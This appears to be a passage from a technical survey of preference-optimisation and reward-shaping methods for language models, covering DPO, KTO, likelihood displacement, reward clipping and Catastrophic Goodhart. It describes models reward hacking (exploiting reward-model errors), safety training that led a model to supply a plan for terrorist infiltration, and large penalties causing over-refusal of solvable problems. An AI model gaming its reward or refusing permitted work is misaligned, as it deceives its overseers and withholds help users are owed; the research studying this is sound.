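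In the notation of *Step-KTO* (2025), a later version for mathematical reasoning, r is log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ), and the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the two policies. The value of a response is

λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) if it is desirable, and λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) if it is not

Training maximises the average value. The constants λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of label. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the sigmoid because Kahneman and Tversky's original function was numerically unstable. They note that a larger β makes the value saturate sooner.

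Each example's value is bounded, but the log-odds aren't, because lowering the probability of an undesirable response always increases the value a little. The slope is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which peaks at the reference point. With β = 0.1, the slope for a harmful answer is still 64% of its maximum at 13.8 nats below the reference point, and 4% at 46 nats below.

Unlike DPO's weight, this slope also shrinks when the model is badly wrong. If training on other prompts made a harmful answer 46 nats more likely than the reference point, KTO would push against it with only 4% of its maximum strength, while DPO would push at close to its maximum strength on a pair that was 46 nats wrong. This makes KTO less sensitive to mislabelled examples, but it could leave the worst mistakes uncorrected, which is the weakness Mohri and Zhong identified in losses that level off.

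Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. In their main comparisons, GPT-4 judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the results don't measure refusals separately.

### Safety training that reduced refusal

An uncapped preference gap does not guarantee strong refusals, even with long training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which training meant only to make models refuse more often had the opposite effect.

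They started with two models that already refused most dangerous requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For prompts, they took 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to harmful answers. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained each model on its own pairs for one epoch, using DPO with β = 0.1.

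On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. One training prompt asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma refused it twice before training but supplied a plan afterwards.

The loss went down throughout, so DPO did widen the gaps between chosen and rejected responses. But the chosen responses also became less likely, by an average of 59 nats in Gemma and 48 in Llama. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good responses, but here much of it moved to harmful ones.

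The cause was the makeup of the pairs. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those pairs, DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. Choosing the winners of such pairs at random gave similar results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals wasn't the cause.

### How preferring one refusal can promote compliance

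Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether a given statement was something they would say. Averaged over runs, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. "Yes" became much more likely early in training.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Its last layer stores a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state, the model's internal summary of the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Each token's score then changes according to how well its vector aligns with that difference.

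An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate represents refusing and the second represents style:

| Token | Vector | Change in score when training prefers "No" to "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1.0, 0.1) | −0.19 |
| Never | (1.2, 0) | −0.24 |
| Yes | (−1.0, 0) | +0.20 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" leaves (−0.2, 0.1), because most of what they share cancels and "Never" is the stronger refusal. "No" gains 0.05 relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains 0.39 relative to "No".

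For whole responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

When models were trained on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, a higher score predicted more displacement, meaning that the chosen responses lost more probability. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of words the two responses in a pair shared didn't predict the effect.

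Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse single DPO updates in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* and reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that lost probability tends to move to responses that were already likely. In one test, they trained a small Qwen model to prefer correct answers to "11 × 12" over wrong ones. The answer that had been most likely before training also became more likely, though it appeared in no training pair. Gemma and Llama complied 20% to 26% of the time before Razin and colleagues' training, so harmful answers were already likely enough to gain probability this way. Initial probability can't be the whole explanation, though, because refusals as a class were even more likely.

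### What restored the refusals

Razin and colleagues' main remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They also tried adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and replacing the pairs with "gold" ones that each contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Other models wrote the responses in the gold pairs, and people labelled them.

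| Training | Change in chosen response, Gemma | Change in chosen response, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59 nats | −48 nats | Fell sharply |
| DPO with the extra term | +20 nats | +29 nats | Didn't fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +55 nats | +25 nats | Didn't fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −46 nats | −28 nats | Rose, by more than with the extra term |

With filtering, the chosen responses still became much less probable, but refusals became more common. One exact wording of a refusal can become much less likely while other refusals become more likely, so the probability of the chosen response is a poor guide to the refusal rate.

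The comparison has some weaknesses. The filtered set had only about 18 pairs. If training made a single pass in batches of 32, it made one update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Some of the benefit could therefore come from stopping early. The gold runs also used a fifth of the learning rate. Still, Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two harmful answers, and both lowered the refusal rate, which supports their diagnosis. Filtering stopped working when they kept more than 15% of the pairs.

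### Whether a bound would have prevented it

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO, which has a finite target. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell even further, by 73 nats in Gemma and 66 in Llama. Training again reduced refusals, and filtering again corrected the problem.

Their coefficient of 0.01 set a loose cap, with a target of 50 nats. A tighter cap would have reduced the damage mainly by reducing all movement. In the single-word experiments, larger coefficients left the probabilities almost unchanged. A modest gap can also come with a large displacement. In the invented example, "Yes" gains almost 8 nats on "No" for every nat that "No" gains on "Never", so a target of 5 nats would still let "Yes" gain 39 nats on "No" if that ratio held.

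Capping the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses doesn't stop both from becoming unlikely, because the gap doesn't show how likely either one is. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) make this point in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves DPO's loss unchanged, and once the gap is wide, the gradient vanishes however unlikely both responses have become. The fading pull is then a drawback, because nothing in the loss makes the chosen response more likely again.

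Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss splits into a part that uses the labels and a label-free penalty for leaving the reference policy. In practice, DPO applies the penalty only to the two responses in each pair. Their method, PRO, extends it to all other responses by treating them as one large group. At the optimum, a chosen refusal gains probability relative to that group, and a rejected response loses probability relative to it. But the group contains nearly all refusals and harmful answers to a dangerous request, and the loss doesn't control how probability is divided between them.

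Other remedies change the shape of the penalty. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that DPO's loss is equally consistent with a problem that penalises changes only to the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high, the best solution to that problem cuts the probability of each response in a pair to at most 1/e of its original value. With a different penalty, this displacement is no longer guaranteed. Their version, SquaredPO, divides β for each response by π(y|x)/πref(y|x), so the loss rises steeply when a chosen response loses probability. In their summarisation tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

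The same division makes the push against a rejected response fade much sooner. With β = 0.1 and the chosen response unchanged, the push has 0.3% of its initial strength once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3.5 nats. SquaredPO could therefore protect a refusal while leaving the probability of a harmful answer far above one in a million, unless the developer repeatedly resets the reference policy.

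Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, add a separate pull towards the reference policy for each of the two responses:

L_Suan = −log σ( log[ π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ] + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ · log[ π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ] )

The sum covers both responses, and the gradient of the second term never exceeds β/2 for either one, so its pull cannot overwhelm the preference. Training Gemma 2 on safety data with DPO made the chosen responses much less likely, a drop that Suan largely avoided.

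That pull creates a finite optimum even when every label agrees. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely and training can adjust each log-probability separately. With τ = 1, the value Cherednichenko and Klypa chose, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 2.5 nats for β = 0.1 and 4.5 nats for β = 0.01, the lowest β they tested. Suan came close to DPO's safety scores on ordinary benchmarks, but those scores can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

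Bounded-DPO's guarantee would have ruled out a 48-nat fall in the chosen refusal's log-probability, at least when training on one pair at a time. But the guarantee covers only that exact wording, so training on pairs in which both responses are refusals could still shift probability from other refusals to harmful answers.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses pairs of similar responses as noisy evidence about whether a small change to the model is an improvement, which may be simpler than training the model to widen the gap between them. A good change should make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which is a stricter test than widening the gap. With KTO, a developer can instead label both refusals in a pair as desirable, which avoids pushing down the probability of either. Razin and colleagues leave open whether KTO suffers from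 displacement in other ways.

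## Clipped and squashed rewards

Developers can also limit the reward itself, by clipping each score to a fixed interval or squashing it with a curve such as the sigmoid. PPO's clipping of probability ratios only slows each update, but bounding the reward can change which policy is best. Researchers showed this effect in video games well before anyone trained chatbots with human feedback.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

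DQN, a DeepMind system from 2015, learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings. Point values vary widely between games, so DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where no reward is larger than 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and a pellet earns 25, but after clipping both earn 1.

The scale of rewards matters because larger rewards produce larger updates. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, measured the gradients of Double DQN, a later version of DQN, on 57 games. Without clipping, the typical gradient sizes for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any one step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude.

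Clipping also changes the goal. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, not how much. This usually did little harm because collecting many rewards of any size suits the design of many Atari games, according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021).

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with PopArt, which subtracts a running mean from the values the network learns to predict and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep its existing predictions the same. Shifting and rescaling all the values together preserves their order, so the agent still pursues the real score. With PopArt, typical gradient sizes spanned less than two orders of magnitude.

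As a result, the agent with clipped rewards had no preference for ghosts over pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, while the PopArt agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly and move to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more points over a long game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this result partly to both agents considering only the next dozen or so seconds. Across the 57 games, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference in score was 0.4%.

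Later Atari agents mostly kept the unclipped rewards and compressed the value estimates instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one set of experiments, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used a squashed reward that capped gains at 5 and losses at 0.3. That encourages exploration, but a developer trying to prevent rare disasters would want a higher cap on losses than on gains.

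### Preference As Reward

The score in a game is the real goal, but in RLHF it comes from a reward model that makes mistakes. A policy can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a small model trained with PPO. When asked for slides on microchips in aerospace, the model wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens".

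Fu and colleagues propose two design principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large scores often don't reflect real quality and make it hard for the critic to learn. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with M responses from the reference policy:

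r_PAR(x, y) = average over m of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m) )

Early in training, the policy's responses resemble the reference responses, so the differences are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. As the policy improves, the sigmoid flattens and the reward approaches 1.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that the new response beats a reference response. So with many reference responses, PAR's reward is a win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model. IPO's objective also uses a win rate, so the two methods have the same best policy if their preferences, comparison responses and KL coefficients match. The previous analysis of win rates therefore also applies to PAR.

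The theoretical argument for stability concerns the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the critic learns to predict. Fu and colleagues prove that if every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million, far too loose to explain stable training. A tighter bound is possible because PAR gives its score only once, at the end of a response. That score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, while the variance of a raw score has no such limit. The KL penalty on each token adds some variance in both cases.

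To test PAR, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the model before PPO. The table shows results after one epoch for the raw reward and for the methods that reshape the reward on both sides. Win rates are adjusted for length, and MT-Bench scores answers from 0 to 10.

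| Reward | Formula | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | – | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw | r | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardised | (r − mean) / standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped | r, kept within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Min-max | (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the difference from reference scores | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

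Clipping did as badly as the raw reward, so a bound is not enough if it can move. A running mean and standard deviation set the clipping interval, so the interval rose whenever the policy's scores rose, and the policy always had more reward to gain. When Fu and colleagues instead put a fixed ceiling on the raw score, a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking.

Min-max scaling succeeded even though it never levels off. For fixed extremes, it subtracts a constant, which doesn't change the best policy, and divides by the range of scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient β by that range. Part of its benefit may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 while keeping the raw reward also lowered the score and raised the win rate, which supports this explanation.

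The comparison evaluates each model after one epoch, when several had long since collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR only slightly affects the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. When they trained for two epochs, the win rate declined with min-max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

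The shape of the curve also mattered. With a steep sigmoid shifted to the right, which rose slowly at first and then abruptly, win rates were low early on and reward hacking followed. Curves centred on the reference scores did better than uncentred ones, and one reference response per prompt was enough for this.

Fu and colleagues then tested PAR on Anthropic's helpfulness data with four models and several training algorithms. With PPO, training on the raw reward eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, and Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed. PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers from the PAR run with Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

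PAR helped less with GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR, while DPO reached about 74%. Qwen ended slightly higher with the raw reward (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so it already removes much of the difference in scale.

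None of these experiments measured refusals. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, and the Anthropic data came from the helpfulness subset. One of the judge's five criteria partly concerned harmful content, but Fu and colleagues report only overall preferences. We have to infer from PAR's objective whether it weakens refusals.

### How far a bounded reward can move the policy

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the total to one. If every reward lies in an interval of length R, the largest possible multiplier is exp(R/β) times the smallest. The odds between any two groups of responses can therefore change by at most that factor, and

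shift in log-odds ≤ R/β

The limit covers the whole class of refusals against the whole class of harmful answers, so it applies directly to the refusal rate.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, which is too little for near-absolute refusal if the model starts out equally likely to refuse or comply. With β = 0.01, the limit is 100 nats, which is far more than enough. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005 in their main comparison, which gives a limit of 200 nats.

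A binary reward, which gives 1 to every refusal and 0 to everything else, reaches the limit exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the formulas for verified answers, such as solutions to maths problems, and they apply equally to refusals. If the reference policy refuses with probability A and the target refusal rate is μ, the required coefficient satisfies

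1/β = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) − log( A / (1 − A) )

| Compliance in the reference policy | Compliance at β = 0.1 | β that reaches one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1 in 22,000 | 0.072 |
| 1% | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.108 |

Dymetman suggests that developers choose μ and derive β from it, because the same β produces very different success rates from different starting points. For refusals, a developer would state the failure rate they will accept and then check whether β allows it.

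Near-absolute refusal does not require a large KL divergence. By Dymetman's formula, if the reference policy refuses half the time, a policy that always refuses has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from it. The best policy stops short of always refusing because the last reductions in compliance add so little reward. Cutting compliance from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises the average reward by only 0.0001. Each further unit of probability moved to refusals raises the average reward by R and the KL penalty by β times the shift in log-odds so far, so the two balance at a shift of R/β.

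As with IPO, this choice normally uses only about half of PAR's range. If the reward model scores all refusals alike and far above all harmful answers, the average rewards of the two groups differ by about 0.5, which gives 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.005.

The gap can be much smaller where the sigmoid is flat. Suppose the reference policy usually gives a fully harmful answer that scores 0, while a partly harmful answer scores 5 and a refusal scores 6. PAR's rewards are 0.9933 for the partly harmful answer and 0.9975 for the refusal. At β = 0.005, this difference moves the log-odds by 0.8 nats in favour of refusing, compared with 200 nats for the raw scores. Capping scores at 5 would give both responses the same reward, and training would then leave their relative odds unchanged. R/β is therefore only the maximum gap, and a developer also has to check that the refusal and its closest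 harmful competitor don't fall on the same flat part of the curve.

Without a KL penalty, β is zero and the limit disappears. Any difference in reward then makes the higher-reward response certain at the optimum. Some systems for training reasoning models omit the penalty, and limiting rewards to 0 or 1 would not prevent near-absolute refusal there.

A small gap still affects the speed. For a policy that either refuses or complies, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of refusing is

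gap × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of refusing. At a constant learning rate, each tenfold cut in compliance therefore takes about ten times as long as the one before, and halving the reward gap doubles the time. PPO implementations that rescale the advantages, as Fu and colleagues' does, remove some of this dependence on the gap.

Lowering β can also make responses less varied. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's mixture of good responses and drops the bad ones. But a real network may be unable to represent that mixture, and then it tends to concentrate on a few responses it can produce reliably. Dymetman demonstrates this with a small model that writes three-token sequences, where 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The model put 97% of its probability on three sequences at β = 0.2 and on a single sequence at β = 0.1.

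*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward itself, not to the KL penalty, which only opposes it. Always giving the same refusal to a nerve-agent request would be acceptable. But if the KL penalty has the same weight, β, for every prompt, a value chosen for refusals could also make stories and advice repetitive.

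### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The main theoretical case for bounding the reward is that a KL penalty may not protect against very large errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error.

The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. Errors have a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards have such a tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence. If the tail comes from errors, these policies may be no more useful than the reference policy.

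Suppose, for example, that the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This would add about 10 or more to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Or it could raise the probability of errors above one million to one in 100,000, which would add about as much reward with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In almost every case the policy would still answer as the reference policy does, so its usefulness would hardly change.

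Bounding the reward prevents this. If every score lies between 0 and 1, giving 1% of the probability to the highest-scoring responses adds at most 0.01 to the average. But Kwa and colleagues warn that the bound must apply to each response. If training squashes the average reward instead, the policy can still reach a high average through a few extreme errors, and all the near-optimal policies may add almost no usefulness.

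The reward models the researchers tested did not appear to have this problem. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with one small and one medium-sized reward model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model with the medium-sized one. The scores for the Llama text looked light-tailed, and only the medium-sized model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence in 1% of its outputs would move more than 13 nats from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

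When errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the policy more and more useful. But reward hacking still happens in practice, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are related to usefulness. A bounded reward protects less against such errors, because it can still score a bad response highly, and a small β then makes that response dominant. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore a good reason to bound the rewards of future systems, but it probably does not explain why PAR worked.

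### Rare catastrophes

Bounding has a less obvious cost when the same response can turn out well or badly. Suppose a request for information about a pathogen usually comes from a student but occasionally from someone planning an attack, and the model cannot tell which. Complying earns 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, while refusing always earns 0. The average for complying is

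0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

so refusing is slightly better. If training clips the reward at −1, the average becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and complying is much better. The table gives the best policy's preference at β = 0.1 from an even start. The sigmoid row uses a refusal as PAR's reference response.

| Reward | Average for complying | Average for refusing | Preference at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
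| Unclipped | −0.01 | 0 | 0.1 nats towards refusing |
| Clipped at −1 | 0.98 | 0 | 9.8 nats towards complying |
| Sigmoid | 0.72 | 0.50 | 2.2 nats towards complying |

Here the bound reverses the choice from refusing to complying, and lowering β makes this wrong choice more extreme. With no KL penalty, the policy with clipped rewards would always comply.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so the large rewards in such cases are correct and clipping them introduces an error. An agent whose rewards are confined to a small interval would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

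If complying earns 1 when no harm results, refusing earns 0, and clipping limits the loss from harm to c, then refusing is best only when the chance of harm exceeds 1/(1 + c), or 50% when c = 1. Research on teaching models to admit ignorance uses the same arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes and a score of 0 for "I don't know". At t = 0.99, the penalty is 99. TruthRL rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, and *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% confidence.

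Experiments confirm that the size of the penalty affects what models do. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering had a higher average reward than "I don't know" unless λ was above 2.34. Below that value, the model kept answering. Clipping the reward at −1 would have brought a larger penalty back into that range.

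At four times the threshold, the model declined even problems it had always solved before training. Penalties large enough to discourage mistakes can therefore cause something like over-refusal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similarly sharp response when it varied the reward for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. Raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.3 took a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions at the higher value, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

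Training can discard the size of a reward even when the reward is unbounded. For example, GRPO might sample five responses to the pathogen request, of which two refuse and three comply. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In about 97% of such groups, no catastrophe occurs, so each compliant response has an advantage of 0.8 and each refusal has −1.2. When one compliant response does cause a catastrophe, its advantage is −2, whether its reward was −100 or −10,000, and the other four responses have about 0.5 each. Averaged over all such groups, the updates push the policy towards complying, even though no one clipped the reward.

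### How much of this loss is avoidable

The reversal happens because training clips each outcome before averaging. If raters or a reward model instead give the whole response one score that accounts for its risks, complying scores −0.01 and refusing scores 0. Clipping at −1 changes neither score, and a sigmoid would preserve their order. RLHF usually scores whole responses, since the reward model scores a text and not the events that follow from it. A request for nerve-agent instructions is simpler still, because raters can prefer the refusal in every case and no rare outcome has to outweigh many good ones. The danger of a reversal is greatest for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, especially if developers take rewards from observed outcomes.

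Reward models trained on preference pairs also learn little about severity, so bounding their rewards removes little of that information. If every rater prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, the pair gets the same label whether the harm is an insult or an epidemic. To express a hundredfold difference in harm, developers would have to collect severity ratings or set the penalties themselves.

Another reply is that extreme scores are unreliable. Fu and colleagues compared the preference probabilities implied by their reward model with win rates from the external judge. The two rose together until the probability reached about 0.8, then the relationship weakened. This is a good reason to limit very high scores, but it gives little reason to limit very low ones, which matter most for catastrophes. Some methods, such as the log-sigmoid transformation, therefore flatten only the high end.

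Rare penalties are also hard to learn from samples. In the pathogen example, the unclipped reward for complying has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of about 10, so estimating the mean to within 0.01 would take about a million samples. A batch of 100 compliant responses has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case training would favour complying. In this close case, then, clipping removes a signal that would have been hard to learn from anyway. With a penalty of 1,000 for the catastrophe, the mean would be −9, and about 500 samples would be enough to establish with reasonable confidence that it was negative.

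Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that rare large values can disrupt learning even when the network needs to learn them. They trained a small network to predict whole numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Without rescaling, only a small step size was safe, and the network made little progress on the ordinary examples between the large ones. With PopArt's rescaling, it learned faster and the large targets did less damage. A penalty of −100 could cause the same difficulty for a critic trained mostly on rewards near 1.

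Rescaling can bound the reward without changing the order of the averages. Dividing every reward in the pathogen example by 101 makes the range exactly 1 and leaves refusing slightly better. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a reward of this kind for factual questions in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* A correct answer gets 1 − τ, a wrong one gets −τ and an abstention gets 0, so the range is always 1, but the ratio of penalty to gain can be as large as the developer wants. At τ = 0.99, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 times the reward for a correct one.

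A high τ weakens the signal for ordinary answers. At τ = 0.99, a correct answer earns only 0.01 more than an abstention. With β = 0.1, that difference raises the log-odds of answering over abstaining by 0.1 nats, which is too little to teach the model much. With β = 0.005, it raises them by 2 nats, and an answer that is certain to be wrong lowers them by 198 nats. A developer who wants a bounded reward to cover both everyday quality and rare disasters therefore needs a small β.

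A correct incentive may not be enough to improve a model. Terven and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in 12 runs, and the changes they tested brought no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the method. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several other projects ran into an "abstention trap" or vanishing gradients. If a model abstains on every sample, all the rewards are equal, so the model can't learn from them when answering would be better.

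Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate network to decide which answers to release. The network released answers to 30.9% of trivia questions, up from 20.2% with a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. With a separate network, developers can set the threshold for releasing an answer according to how bad a mistake would be, without using a large penalty to train the model.

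## One-sided limits and separate safety constraints

Very high scores are the least reliable, and very low ones matter most for avoiding catastrophes. A developer could therefore cap gains but leave penalties uncapped, or remove harm from the reward and limit it separately.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score with

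u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

where r_ref(x) is the score of a response that counts as good enough for that prompt. The new score is −0.69 at the reference and approaches 0 above it. Far below the reference, it falls by almost one point for every point that r loses. Gains therefore have a ceiling, but penalties have no floor.

Wang and colleagues derive the formula by requiring the trained policy to multiply each response's starting probability by P(good)^(1/β), where P(good) is the chance that the response is good. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies that probability by exp(u/β), so it meets the requirement when u is log P(good). If "good" means that a rater would prefer the response to the reference response, P(good) equals σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model.

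Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 0.1, raw scores multiply the odds of the better response by about ten billion, compared with 1.1 for transformed scores. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish reliably between two responses this good, so the raw scores mostly amplify noise.

For refusals, the result depends on where the reference lies. The table assumes that a refusal scores 5 points more than a harmful answer and that β is 0.1:

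| Reward | Reference response | Shift towards refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | 50 nats |
| Log-sigmoid | The refusal | 43 nats |
| Log-sigmoid | The harmful answer | 6.9 nats |
| PAR, bounded on both sides | The refusal | 4.9 nats |

When the refusal is the reference, the log-sigmoid reduces the raw gap by at most 0.69 points, however large it is. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as their harmlessness reference, so their method still allows near-absolute refusal.

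### Adding scores as a logical "and"

Adding raw scores for helpfulness and harmlessness lets a high score for one make up for a low score for the other. Transformed scores are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. If raters judge the two qualities of a given response independently, the product is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless.

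For example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the products of their chances are 0.81 and 0.45. At β = 0.1, the transformed reward multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by nearly 400.

A refusal of a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful, so it is not balanced. Suppose a refusal scores 4 points below the helpfulness reference and matches the harmlessness reference, while a harmful answer scores 4 points above the helpfulness reference and 6 below the harmlessness reference. At β = 0.1, the raw scores favour complying by 20 nats, and the transformed scores favour refusing by 13. But if the harmful answer were only 4 points below the harmlessness reference, the transformed scores would favour complying too. The "and" gives refusals no special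 protection, because the penalty for being unhelpful is unbounded, just like the penalty for doing harm.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, repeating the runs with different KL penalties. As judged by two larger models, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at every distance from the reference policy. Policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. They also relied less on writing lists and telling users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer, both of which the raw reward encouraged.

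Combining the two transformed scores also beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. Part of this gain was unrelated to stable training, because it also appeared when Wang and colleagues sampled up to 191 answers from the untrained policy and kept the one with the highest combined score.

In separate tests on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw reward, because a score of 0 means different things for different prompts.

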